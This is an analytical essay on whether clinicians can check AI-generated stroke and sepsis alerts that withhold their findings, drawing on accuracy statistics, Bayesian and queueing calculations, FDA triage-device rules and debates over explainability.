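# Whether clinicians can verify AI-generated clinical alerts when the underlying basis is withheld

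## What an alert-only system shows and what it leaves out

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Much of it works by sending an alert, a message that a patient or scan may need attention, when a model's output crosses a threshold. An alert-only system sends that message without the finding (what the model detected and, in an image, where) or the reasons behind it. The clinician still has to decide what to do. AHRQ, the US government agency for health-care quality research, calls the clinician in this arrangement "the final filter" and adds that clinicians often have limited insight into how the software reached its conclusion.

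In February 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Viz.AI market ContaCT, an application that alerts stroke specialists to a suspected large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries. The FDA's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology* (2018), describes how it works. The hospital's system sends a server a copy of the patient's CT angiogram, an X-ray scan that uses contrast dye to show the blood vessels. The software identifies the large vessels, measures how far the dye extends along them and compares that length with a fixed threshold of 60 mm. If the length is below the threshold, the specialist gets a phone notification of a suspected blockage and a recommendation to review the images. A link opens a compressed copy of the scan, which the specialist can scroll through and enlarge. The copy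 does not mark the suspected blockage, and the specialist does not see the measured length, although any stroke doctor could understand a single number in millimeters.

The other alert concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) built a model called EWS 2.0 for the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals to predict severe sepsis in patients outside intensive care. It combines 100 decision trees and uses 587 features, including laboratory results, vital signs and how fast some of these changed over the previous 24 hours. When it fires, nurses get an alert in the electronic record and doctors get a text message. They see that EWS 2.0 has fired for this patient, along with recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital signs. The hospital asks them to assess the patient at the bedside but doesn't require any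 particular treatment. The displayed results help the nurse judge the patient, but the nurse cannot work out from them which of the 587 features pushed the score over the alert threshold.

### The layers of disclosure

A designer can show or withhold at least six things, and can decide about each one separately.

| Layer | ContaCT stroke alert | EWS 2.0 sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert | Phone notification | Message in the record or by text |
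| Risk score | Not shown | Not part of the message |
| Input data | Compressed scan on the phone, full scan on a workstation | Recent results and vital signs, with the rest in the chart |
| Finding and location | Condition named, artery not marked | Condition named, no image to mark |
| Reasons | Not shown | Not part of the message |
| Accuracy record | In the product's labeling | In a journal article |

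When a system withholds the finding, the scan or the chart usually remains available. The FDA makes ContaCT's users responsible for viewing the uncompressed images before they make decisions about care, and radiologists read every scan as usual whether or not an alert went out. But the alert doesn't show the specialist where to look, so the specialist has to search the whole scan for something the software has, in some sense, already located.

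Two people can also receive different layers of the same alert. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A nurse with a tablet sees a card for each patient, red if the score is above 60% and black if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. The nurse then telephones the emergency physician, who never sees the screen, and passes on the risk category. For the accuracy layer, the Duke team wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label, with test results and a warning not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation.

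### Five causes of a missing basis

The basis of an alert is everything that supports it: the input data, the finding, the reasons and the model's record of accuracy. Whether anyone could supply a missing part depends largely on why it is missing.

ContaCT leaves the scan unmarked because of its regulatory class. The FDA created that class, computer-aided triage and notification (CADt), for ContaCT and defined it to exclude marking or highlighting a location in the original image. The product is now Viz LVO, and its 2022 clearance file, also on Innolitics, still describes it as "notification-only".

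Trade secrecy is harder to establish because the parties dispute it. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplies a sepsis model to hundreds of US hospitals. University of Michigan researchers who tested it complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that hospital administrators can see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports both positions. They are compatible, because a formula that administrators can see may still be no use to a nurse on a night shift. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a penalized logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of the patient's values, so it would be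 mathematically easy to list the largest terms.

Some designers leave the basis out to keep the screen simple. At Saint Louis University Hospital, according to Aquino (2019), Epic's pop-up notifies the clinician of a risk of sepsis. The clinician can then open the standard set of sepsis orders or record that the symptoms do not fit, that the patient needs further assessment, or that treatment is already in place. Sendak and colleagues defend this kind of simplicity. They point out that doctors act on blood tests every day without knowing how the laboratory produced the result, and that one US health system cut pressure sores by 80% after reducing 30 pages of guidelines to two measures. The comparison with blood tests is good, but it depends on the regulators who make sure that laboratories are reliable. Sendak and colleagues themselves call the regulation of machine learning in health care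 "nascent", which leaves much of that work to each hospital.

In other systems, nobody can state the reasons for an alert. Sepsis Watch uses a recurrent neural network, a model that processes measurements in sequence through many layers of learned weights. Its developers judged that users could not reliably understand how its inputs relate to its outputs, and they made no deliberate effort to explain the relationship. They also thought reasons mattered less here because US rules promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. Doctors still asked for reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro told the magazine WIRED for *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Some staff came up with their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched the record for keywords.

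The last cause is the limit of human perception. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, but cardiologists ordinarily measure how strongly the heart pumps with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan. In 2019 Attia and colleagues trained a neural network on ECGs paired with echocardiograms from over 44,000 patients, and it learned to identify a seriously weakened heart from the ECG alone. According to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs for Detection of Structural, Metabolic and Systemic Disease*, a human reader cannot extract this information from the same tracing. Highlighting part of the tracing would therefore not help a cardiologist much. The FDA could permit a location mark and Epic could display its formula, but for the ECG there is no human-readable reason to disclose.

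### Two senses of verification

A clinician who wants to check an alert could be after either of two things. Verifying the conclusion means checking from the patient or the raw data whether the alert is right. Verifying the basis means checking whether the model's own grounds for it are sound. The ECG model allows the first without the second. A cardiologist can order an echocardiogram and see whether the heart is weak, while the network's grounds stay obscure. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* rates the usual tools for explaining such models as only a partial help. (Even the check on the conclusion has a catch. Among patients whose echocardiogram did not show a weak heart, those with a positive ECG result were about four times as likely to develop one later, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably early.)

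A sepsis alert can be correct even though its basis is poor, or wrong even though its basis seems sound. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model draws on the patient's record, so its score rises after the orders and the alert fires. Tests later confirm sepsis, but the basis was poor because the alert only reflected what the doctor already suspected. Now suppose nobody has ordered anything, and the score rises because the patient has a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The basis seems sound because the readings are accurate and both are recognized signs of sepsis. However, the alert is wrong because the patient is bleeding internally and has no infection.

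Kamran and colleagues found signs that the first of these happens with Epic's model. They measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis. Records hold less data early in a stay, which could explain some of the drop, but a model that detected sepsis on its own should have done better than chance.

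Displaying reasons does not always let clinicians check the basis of an alert, because the reasons may be wrong too. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed intensive-care clinicians a correct warning that a patient would deteriorate, with the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. One method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did. A clinician who saw only the second list would have had a correct alert with a misleading explanation.

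### Measures of accuracy

When clinicians can't see the basis for an alert, their best guide to it may be how often earlier alerts were right. Three measures describe this, and counts from two Houston emergency departments show how they differ. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits during 2023 and examines whether sepsis began within six hours of an alert.

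| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 550 | 6,633 |
| No alert | 3,180 | 135,522 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 550 of 3,730, or 14.7%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 95.3%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 7.6%, or about one in thirteen. A clinician who receives an alert needs the PPV most. Even a high specificity is nearly useless for judging an alert, because flagging a small percentage of a very large healthy group still produces thousands of false alarms.

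For the same reason, PPV depends on how common the condition is. ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6% in a test on 300 scans, half of which showed a blockage. At that rate, about 89% of its alerts would be correct. If only one scan in ten showed a blockage, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 1,000 scans would produce about 88 true alerts and 94 false ones, a PPV of just under half.

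An alert's accuracy also depends on the threshold the hospital sets. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. Giannini and colleagues chose theirs to produce about ten alerts a day across three hospitals, accepting a sensitivity of 26% to get a PPV of 29%. The Michigan researchers who criticized Epic's model found a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% at their hospital's threshold. Epic replied that such a low threshold suits a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would work better for attending physicians.

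Whether an alert counts as correct depends on when the sepsis has to occur. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, the PPV in Houston rose from 7.6% to 31.4%, with no change in the software. The higher figure includes alerts that came after the sepsis had begun, so it overstates how well the model works as an early warning. Still, a doctor who went to the bedside because of one of those late alerts would have found a patient with sepsis.

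### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. AHRQ considers it a particular risk under time pressure or a heavy workload, conditions found in most emergency departments. It can lead a clinician to follow a wrong alert. One Duke doctor advised coworkers to trust Sepsis Watch because it was probably smarter than clinicians. It can also lead a clinician to overlook a patient because no alert came, especially if the clinician knows that most patients without an alert don't have sepsis. In Houston, 97.7% of visits without an alert involved no sepsis, but the figure was 98% when Ostermayer and colleagues simulated an alert that fired at random. Sepsis is rare enough that almost any system would produce a similarly high percentage, and 3,180 of the Houston patients without an alert had sepsis.

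Clinicians who get too many alerts start to dismiss them without much thought, a problem called alert fatigue. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke had a sepsis pop-up that fired over 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff canceled 86% of its notifications. False alarms interrupt doctors, and so do correct alerts about something they already know. In half of the Houston visits that had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had started.

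The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. On an alert-only screen, true and false alerts can look the same, so the clinician has to check the patient or the scan to tell them apart. That takes time, and on a busy shift it is quicker to accept all the alerts or dismiss them all.

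## What a clinician can check, in theory

Checking an alert reduces doubt but rarely removes it. The remaining doubt depends on how common the condition is and how accurate the software and the person checking are. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these three factors.

### An alert followed by an empty search

The odds of disease after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio: how often that result occurs in people with the disease, divided by how often it occurs in people without it. In ContaCT's premarket test, the software flagged 87.8% of scans that showed a blockage and 10.4% of scans that didn't, a ratio of 8.4. If 10% of scans show a blockage, the odds are 1 to 9 before the alert and 8.4 to 9 after it, which is a probability of 48%. If only 2% do, the odds are 1 to 49 before the alert and 8.4 to 49 after it, a probability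 of 15%. These results are imprecise because the test was small. The 95% confidence interval for specificity in the file on Innolitics runs from 83.7% to 93.9%, and that range alone would put the 48% anywhere from 37% to 62%.

The starting percentage has to come from the scans that the software analyzes. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15.0% of CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, were positive at the University of Chicago. Those positive scans made up only 0.32% of all the exams that the same radiologists read. A radiologist who used the 0.32% figure to judge the alerts would distrust them far too much.

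Suppose 10% of scans show a blocked artery, and a reader detects 90% of blockages and correctly clears 95% of healthy scans. The reader searches a flagged scan properly and finds nothing. This result occurs in 10% of scans with a blockage and 95% of scans without one, so it multiplies the odds of a blockage by 0.105, and the chance of one falls from 48% to 9%. Without the software's flag, the same result would leave a 1.2% chance.

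The more reliable an alert is, the harder it is for a reader to dismiss. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, by Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), averages the published accuracy of 12 FDA-cleared products for large vessel occlusion, giving 92.4% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity. With those figures, the chance that a flagged patient has an occlusion after a reader searches and finds none rises from 9% to 11%. At the paper's 12.5% prevalence, it reaches 14%.

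All of this assumes that the reader and the software err independently, so that a blockage the software misses is no harder for the reader than any other. That is probably not quite true, since a blurred scan is harder for both to read. The table compares independence with two extremes, keeping everyone's overall accuracy the same. In one, the software misses every blockage that the reader misses. In the other, the software wrongly flags every healthy scan that the reader wrongly flags.

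| Chance of a blockage when | Independent errors | Shared misses | Shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, reader finds nothing | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| Alert, reader finds a blockage | 94% | 95% | 64% |
| No alert, reader finds nothing | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

If both miss the same faint blockages, the flagged ones are all conspicuous, and an empty search settles the matter. But then the absence of an alert is worth nothing: 1.3% is no better than an empty search without software. Shared false alarms do a different kind of damage. When a naturally narrow artery looks blocked to both, the reader's agreement is partly an echo, and a finding that seemed 94% certain is closer to 64%. Real readers will fall somewhere between these extremes, and an alert gives them no way of knowing where. (Knowing about the alert may also change how they read. Some will search longer, and some will start to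 see blockages that aren't there.)

### Confirming a spot and searching a scan

In 1,000 such scans, the software flags about 98 in which the reader then finds no blockage. Nine of them contain a blockage that the reader overlooked, and the other 89 contain something harmless that set off the software. The reader cannot separate the two groups without knowing what the software detected, which a location mark would show. The reader can then examine that stretch of artery closely. If the mark sits on a blur caused by the patient moving, the reader can discount the alert and return to the ordinary 1.2% chance of a blockage. If a reader missed only 2% of blockages at a marked spot, compared with 10% in a whole scan, finding nothing there would leave a 2% chance of a blockage.

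*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to explain the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Finding out whether a maze has a way through may require trying every passage. If a computer answers "yes" and draws the path, a person only has to trace it and check that it crosses no walls. Computer scientists call such a path a certificate, and many problems that are very slow to solve are quick to check with one. An alert that gives no location is like a "yes" without the path, so the clinician must search for the problem, trust the alert or ignore it.

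A mark can confirm a finding, but it can't rule one out. A path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, and a harmless spot doesn't prove that the rest of the scan is clear. The check can also fail when the task is to choose among several answers. Fok and Weld expect that if a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest, drawing a path to one of them would help very little, because the person still has to find the other two. Many diagnoses pose the same problem. A nurse who confirms a fast pulse and low blood pressure still has to decide between sepsis and internal bleeding.

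An alert is harder to verify from a marked chart entry than from a marked spot on a scan. A radiologist who sees a blocked artery at the marked spot has confirmed the diagnosis. An alert from EWS 2.0, the Pennsylvania sepsis model, could point to one laboratory result among its 587 inputs, and the nurse could confirm the number in seconds, but that would not establish whether the patient has an infection.

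### When checking costs more than the alert is worth

A check is worth making if the chance of finding something, multiplied by the benefit of finding it, outweighs the burden of checking. The benefit counts only if the finding would change the patient's care and nobody would otherwise have made it in time.

Suppose a search takes ten minutes and the reader detects 90% of blockages. Finding each blockage then takes 23 minutes of searching if the PPV is 48%, and 76 minutes if it is 15%. Of the sepsis alerts in Houston, 7.6% were correct within six hours, so ten-minute bedside assessments would take more than two hours for each patient with sepsis, even if the assessments were always right.

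For imaging, the first search adds almost no work, because a radiologist has to read the scan anyway. A second search, after the first has found nothing, takes extra time. If a second reader of equal skill went through the 98 flagged scans that looked empty, and erred independently of the first, the hospital would spend about two hours of reading for each additional blockage found. That is probably worthwhile for a stroke, but probably not for a condition that can wait until the morning. If the alert marked a spot that took one minute to check, a second look would be worthwhile in most cases, and even a rough location would help. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would reduce the effort of checking enough to be useful.

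Sometimes a clinician should act on an alert without checking it. If a doctor would order an inexpensive blood test whether the chance of sepsis was 8% or 30%, spending an hour in the chart to work out which it is cannot improve that decision.

### Why a forecast cannot be confirmed

When a specialist opens a scan, the artery is already either blocked or not, but a forecast concerns something that may not have happened yet. When EWS 2.0 issues an alert, the severe sepsis it predicts may be hours away, and no examination at that moment can show whether the alert is right. The nurse can confirm that the inputs are accurate and that the patient looks ill, but both can be true of a patient who then recovers.

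A normal examination is also weaker evidence against a forecast than against a present finding. Giannini and colleagues set their threshold for a PPV of 29%. Suppose that 90% of the patients who will stay well look well now, as do 60% of those who will deteriorate (both figures are invented for illustration). If the doctor finds that a flagged patient looks well, the chance of deterioration falls only from 29% to 21%. Earlier warnings are more useful, but a bedside examination is less able to refute them, because more of the patients who will deteriorate still look well.

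Chance is part of the difficulty. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records who receive the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. The bank had no way to tell them apart, so it would be odd to say it was right to rely on the prediction in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld therefore object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the output was right, because nobody can apply that definition until the outcome is known. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the system can be expected to do better than the person would alone. This is clearly the better standard for forecasts, though it requires clinicians to know the system's error rate and their own.

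Treatment makes it harder to tell, even later, whether an alert was right. If the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the antibiotics may have worked. A hospital can do somewhat better by counting outcomes across hundreds of patients and comparing them with outcomes for similar patients from before the alerts began. This checks the model's overall record, but the nurse who received tonight's alert still has the same 29% to go on.

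### Whether justified use requires an explanation

Philosophers have mostly discussed these problems as a question about justification: when may a clinician act on the output of a system that nobody can explain? Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two opposing answers. The Explanation View requires an account of why the software produced this particular output. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

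1. Clinicians must be able to justify their decisions.
2. They can justify relying on a piece of evidence only if they understand it.
3. A clinician who doesn't know why the software produced an output doesn't understand it as evidence.
4. So a clinician who has no explanation is not justified in relying on the output.

Holm's strongest supporting example is a decision shared by doctor and patient. A system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor knows that the system is very accurate but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives, and so cannot discuss those reasons with her, although they are what she most needs to discuss.

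Critics mostly dispute that the available explanations would give the doctor this understanding. A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to the model but not what about it mattered, and people tend to assume it was whatever they themselves find important. Most explanations of complex models are also post hoc, meaning that a second program approximates the model's behavior after the fact. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Holm replies that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it explains how real gases behave. Hatherley et al. add that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and their colleagues rely on them anyway.

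These replies show that an imperfect explanation can be worth having, but it doesn't follow that acting without one is unjustified. Holm accepts that proven accuracy may be enough when there is no shared decision to make. Most alerts involve no such decision; a stroke patient, for example, doesn't choose whether a specialist opens the scan.

Hatherley and colleagues also describe a "reconciliation problem", in which a clinician who disagrees with a system and cannot see its reasoning has no rational way to resolve the disagreement. The Bayes example suggests that this is half right. If the error rates are known, a reader who finds nothing on a flagged scan can combine the two opinions and arrive at 9%. But the reader still cannot tell which nine of every hundred such scans the 9% refers to.

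Holm calls the opposing answer the Validation View:

1. Doctors are justified in using a drug once good trials have shown that it works, even if nobody knows how.
2. Researchers can test medical software to the same standard.
3. So clinicians are justified in using software that has passed such tests, with or without an explanation.

Medical history supports the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Some supporters of the Validation View go further and argue that insisting on explainable software is a "lethal prejudice" if it is less accurate.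 Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) dispute that charge.

The second premise is weaker in practice. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas ContaCT's main premarket test measured only accuracy on stored scans. A model can also be accurate about a different question from the one its users have in mind. For example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The rating correctly predicted deaths under normal care, but patients could have died if doctors had used it to decide whom to send home.

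Defenders of validation reasonably answer that hospitals should use the software only for the task on which it was tested, but this requires someone at the hospital to know what that task was. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) find both camps' solutions limited and propose "institutional explanations", which cover things such as how the developers designed the system, what they did about bias and how they worked with its users. Such an explanation would have helped with the asthma patients. Neither it nor a flawless trial would help a clinician decide about one scan, because both concern the system's general record.

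Fok and Weld start from what an explanation is for:

1. An explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person tell correct answers from incorrect ones.
2. It does this only if it lets the person check the answer more cheaply than by solving the whole problem.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer and don't allow such a check.
4. So most explanations don't improve decisions.

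Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments, in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system and its explanations. They classified the explanations in five tasks as letting people check the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did as well with only the system's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld presumably knew the results when they classified the explanations. The five successful tasks involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, and only one of the 29 tasks was a hospital decision, about treating sepsis.

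An explanation of the model's reasoning can still expose a gross error. If software that diagnoses lung cancer highlights something outside the lung, the radiologist has reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because a model often errs for plausible reasons. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a careful reader who rejects the reason may then reject a correct answer. Hatherley and colleagues think explanations can also help users learn to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs do. That benefit builds up over many cases, while Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

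For a stroke alert, Fok and Weld's argument favors showing where the suspected stroke is over explaining why the system flagged it. For a sepsis forecast, nothing on the screen could meet their standard, so the clinician has to rely on validation. This fits the review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical systems.

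### Alerts that only change the reading order

Some alerts only move a scan up the radiologist's list. Verifying these may seem unnecessary, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. A false alarm therefore seems harmless, and a patient whom the software misses seems no worse off than without it.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows that the second half of this is false. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA, 2024) models a radiologist who averages ten minutes per scan, with scans arriving at random and filling 80% of the radiologist's time. One scan in ten shows the condition, and the radiologist sets aside any unflagged scan when a flagged one arrives. Without software, the average wait is 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or 40 minutes. Software with ContaCT's accuracy would flag 18.1% of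 the scans, which would fill 14.5% of the radiologist's time. Flagged scans wait only for other flagged scans, so their average wait is 10 × 0.145 / (1 − 0.145), or just under 2 minutes. Unflagged scans wait an average of 48 minutes. The average over all scans is still 40 minutes, because reordering the scans doesn't reduce the time it takes to read them.

The 12% of patients with a blockage whom the software misses therefore wait eight minutes longer than they would have without it. Patients with a blockage still gain about 33 minutes on average. That is a large benefit, since Thompson, Levine and colleagues cite figures showing that 3.9% of patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes saved. In a quiet department, both the gains and the delays shrink to a few minutes. The model appears realistic, since its predictions for the University of Chicago fell within the margin of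 error of the savings that Thompson, Fergus and colleagues measured there.

Patients with other urgent conditions have no such gain to offset the delay. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a list that contained blocked arteries and two kinds of bleeding around the brain, with software for the blockages and only one kind of bleeding. Patients with the other kind waited significantly longer than they would have without any software. Lowering the threshold for an alert doesn't necessarily help. In a simpler simulation with software for blockages only, patients with blockages saved the most time when the software flagged about 20% of the scans without one. Beyond that point, false alarms crowded the front of the list, and the delay for patients with bleeding grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. If the radiologist finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one, both the savings and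 the delays fall by about a fifth.

The radiologist verifies such an alert by reading the scan, and so doesn't need to check it beforehand. The hospital needs to verify the software's accuracy and look for harm among patients who had no alert.

These calculations also assume that an alert doesn't change how long a scan takes to read. Thompson, Levine and colleagues doubt this, suggesting that a radiologist may spend longer on a false alarm, wondering whether the software picked up signs that the radiologist missed. The radiologist in the first example is in this position, having found nothing and having no way to learn where to look. If each false alarm took 15 minutes to read, and every other scan still took ten, the average wait for an unflagged scan would rise from 48 minutes to about 70.

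## What regulations and product files say must be shown or withheld

US rules prohibit imaging triage software from marking locations on a scan, which is often why a radiologist has to search a flagged scan without knowing where to look. For software that works from the patient's record, by contrast, US law exempts some products from device regulation if their developers disclose enough for a clinician to review the basis for the output.

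### The rule against location marks

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) established 21 CFR 892.2080, the federal regulation for CADt software. This software notifies designated clinicians that a time-sensitive image is available, but does not "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location" in that image. It also leaves every scan in the radiologist's queue.

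The entry for this software in the FDA's *Product Classification* database is stricter, excluding any information from the image analysis other than triage and notification. This exclusion covers numbers as well as arrows, which would explain why ContaCT's users never see its measurement in millimeters.

Developers who want to show more can apply under one of three neighboring classes.

| Class | Regulation | What the software may show |
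|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (CADt) | 892.2080 | That a scan may need urgent review |
| Detection (CADe) | 892.2070 | Parts of an image that may be abnormal |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | 892.2060 | A diagnostic score for a suspicious spot that the user has picked out |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | 892.2090 | Suspicious spots and an assessment of them |

All four belong to class II, the middle of the three US risk classes for devices. In January 2020, the FDA loosened its control of software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules and tooth decay by moving it down from class III, the strictest. The same issue of the Federal Register carried the CADt order, which defines CADt software as not marking the location of a finding.

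The CADt order gives no separate reason for the prohibition, but one of the five risks it lists for triage software is that clinicians might use a notification as a diagnosis. A bare notification presumably makes that less likely. It may also require less testing. According to the FDA's decision summary for ContaCT, reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, Viz.ai didn't run a reader study, in which doctors interpret scans with and without the software, because the product has no diagnostic output other than the notification.

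The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents physicians and medical physicists, describes requirements for "improved reader performance" in the existing rules for software that detects or diagnoses. Harrison.ai, which sells such software, complains in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that reader studies are costly and often unlike real practice. A developer who leaves out the location mark can reach the market without one, by testing the software alone. This gives developers a strong incentive to leave the mark out, although the FDA doesn't describe that as the purpose of the rule.

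It is reasonable to require developers who want their software to mark a scan to show that readers do better with the mark, because it can draw the reader's eye away from the rest of the scan. The CADt rule avoids that problem by excluding marks, but readers then lose the quick check that a mark allows.

Viz.ai applied for ContaCT in September 2017 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of devices that would otherwise fall into class III by default. The FDA's order made ContaCT's main features the definition of a new class. Later developers whose products fit that definition can use the quicker 510(k) route, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A competitor who added an arrow to the scan would fall outside the definition and have to find another class.

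The same regulation requires fairly detailed information about accuracy, but it does not entitle the specialist to know what the software detected in a particular case. The labeling must describe the intended patients, the situations in which the software may fail, and the test results with confidence intervals, including results for subgroups of patients and types of scanner. For ContaCT, this information is in the appendices of the user manual.

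### What the FDA accepted as evidence for ContaCT

The 300 scans in Viz.ai's accuracy test came from two US sites. The patients were older than 22 and had undergone a stroke assessment. At least two neuroradiologists judged each scan, and another decided when they disagreed. The company could exclude scans with metal artifacts, missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 mm or no visible contrast dye. ContaCT also filters out unsuitable scans in ordinary use, so a specialist who receives no message may not know whether the software found the scan clear or couldn't analyze it.

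Besides accuracy, Viz.ai compared how long it took for a specialist to hear about a blockage with ContaCT and under usual care. It took the usual-care times from radiology reports that recorded when the radiologist contacted the specialist. Only 85 of the 300 cases had such a record, and ContaCT had correctly detected a blockage in 44 of them.

| Time from scan to notification (44 cases) | Usual care | ContaCT |
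|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.7 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Median | 51.5 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

ContaCT was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. The results ranged from 206 minutes faster to 13 minutes slower. The FDA acknowledged that these cases might not be typical, since they are only about a third of the blockages ContaCT detected, but thought a 51-minute difference was too large for bias to explain. That seems right, at least about the delay.

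However, the two times measure different events. The specialist heard after 59 minutes from a radiologist who had looked at the scan and found a blockage, but would have received ContaCT's alert after 7 minutes, when nobody had yet checked the suspected blockage. The FDA calls the two measures "directly analogous", but part of the 51 minutes is the time a radiologist took to get to the scan and verify the conclusion. With ContaCT, the specialist has to do that work after the alert arrives. The time from scan to confirmed blockage would have been a fairer comparison, but the summary doesn't report it.

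The test also did not measure patient outcomes. For those, the FDA relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a stroke patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. By that estimate, saving 51 minutes would add about seven months, assuming treatment starts 51 minutes sooner. The FDA notes that after the notification, getting the patient into treatment is up to the regional health system.

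In weighing benefits against risks, the FDA considered each possible result:

- If ContaCT correctly flags a blockage, the specialist gets involved sooner.
- If it misses one, radiologists still read the scan as usual, so the patient is no worse off than before.
- If it flags a healthy scan, the specialist looks at the images and disregards the alert. This takes a small amount of the specialist's time and doesn't affect the patient.
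- If it correctly stays silent, nothing changes.

The FDA concluded that early notification "significantly outweighs the minimal risk" of that lost time. The summary doesn't quantify the time, and its effect depends on how often the specialist loses it. The earlier calculations showed that about half of the alerts could be false, and a specialist who searches for a blockage and finds none still can't rule one out, so disregarding an alert is harder than the FDA's account implies.

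The claim that a missed blockage does no harm assumes that people behave as they would without the software. A specialist who gets used to receiving ContaCT's alerts first may find the absence of an alert reassuring. The FDA also lists a risk that alerts will push other patients' scans down the queue, as queueing theory predicts, but classes this risk as minor.

### A clearance from 2025

The design has barely changed since. In November 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage for abdominal CT scans. It looks for gas in the abdomen outside the bowel, which can mean the bowel has a hole in it. According to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, the radiologist gets a pop-up notification and a compressed, low-quality grayscale preview. The preview is captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only" and does not mark the finding.

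Aidoc tested the software on 394 stored scans from six US sites, with three senior radiologists providing the reference diagnosis. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity 94.6%, both higher than ContaCT's. But if one abdominal scan in 50 showed free gas (an illustrative figure), 1,000 scans would produce about 19 correct alerts and 53 false ones. The radiologist would have to search the abdomen for gas to rule out each false alert.

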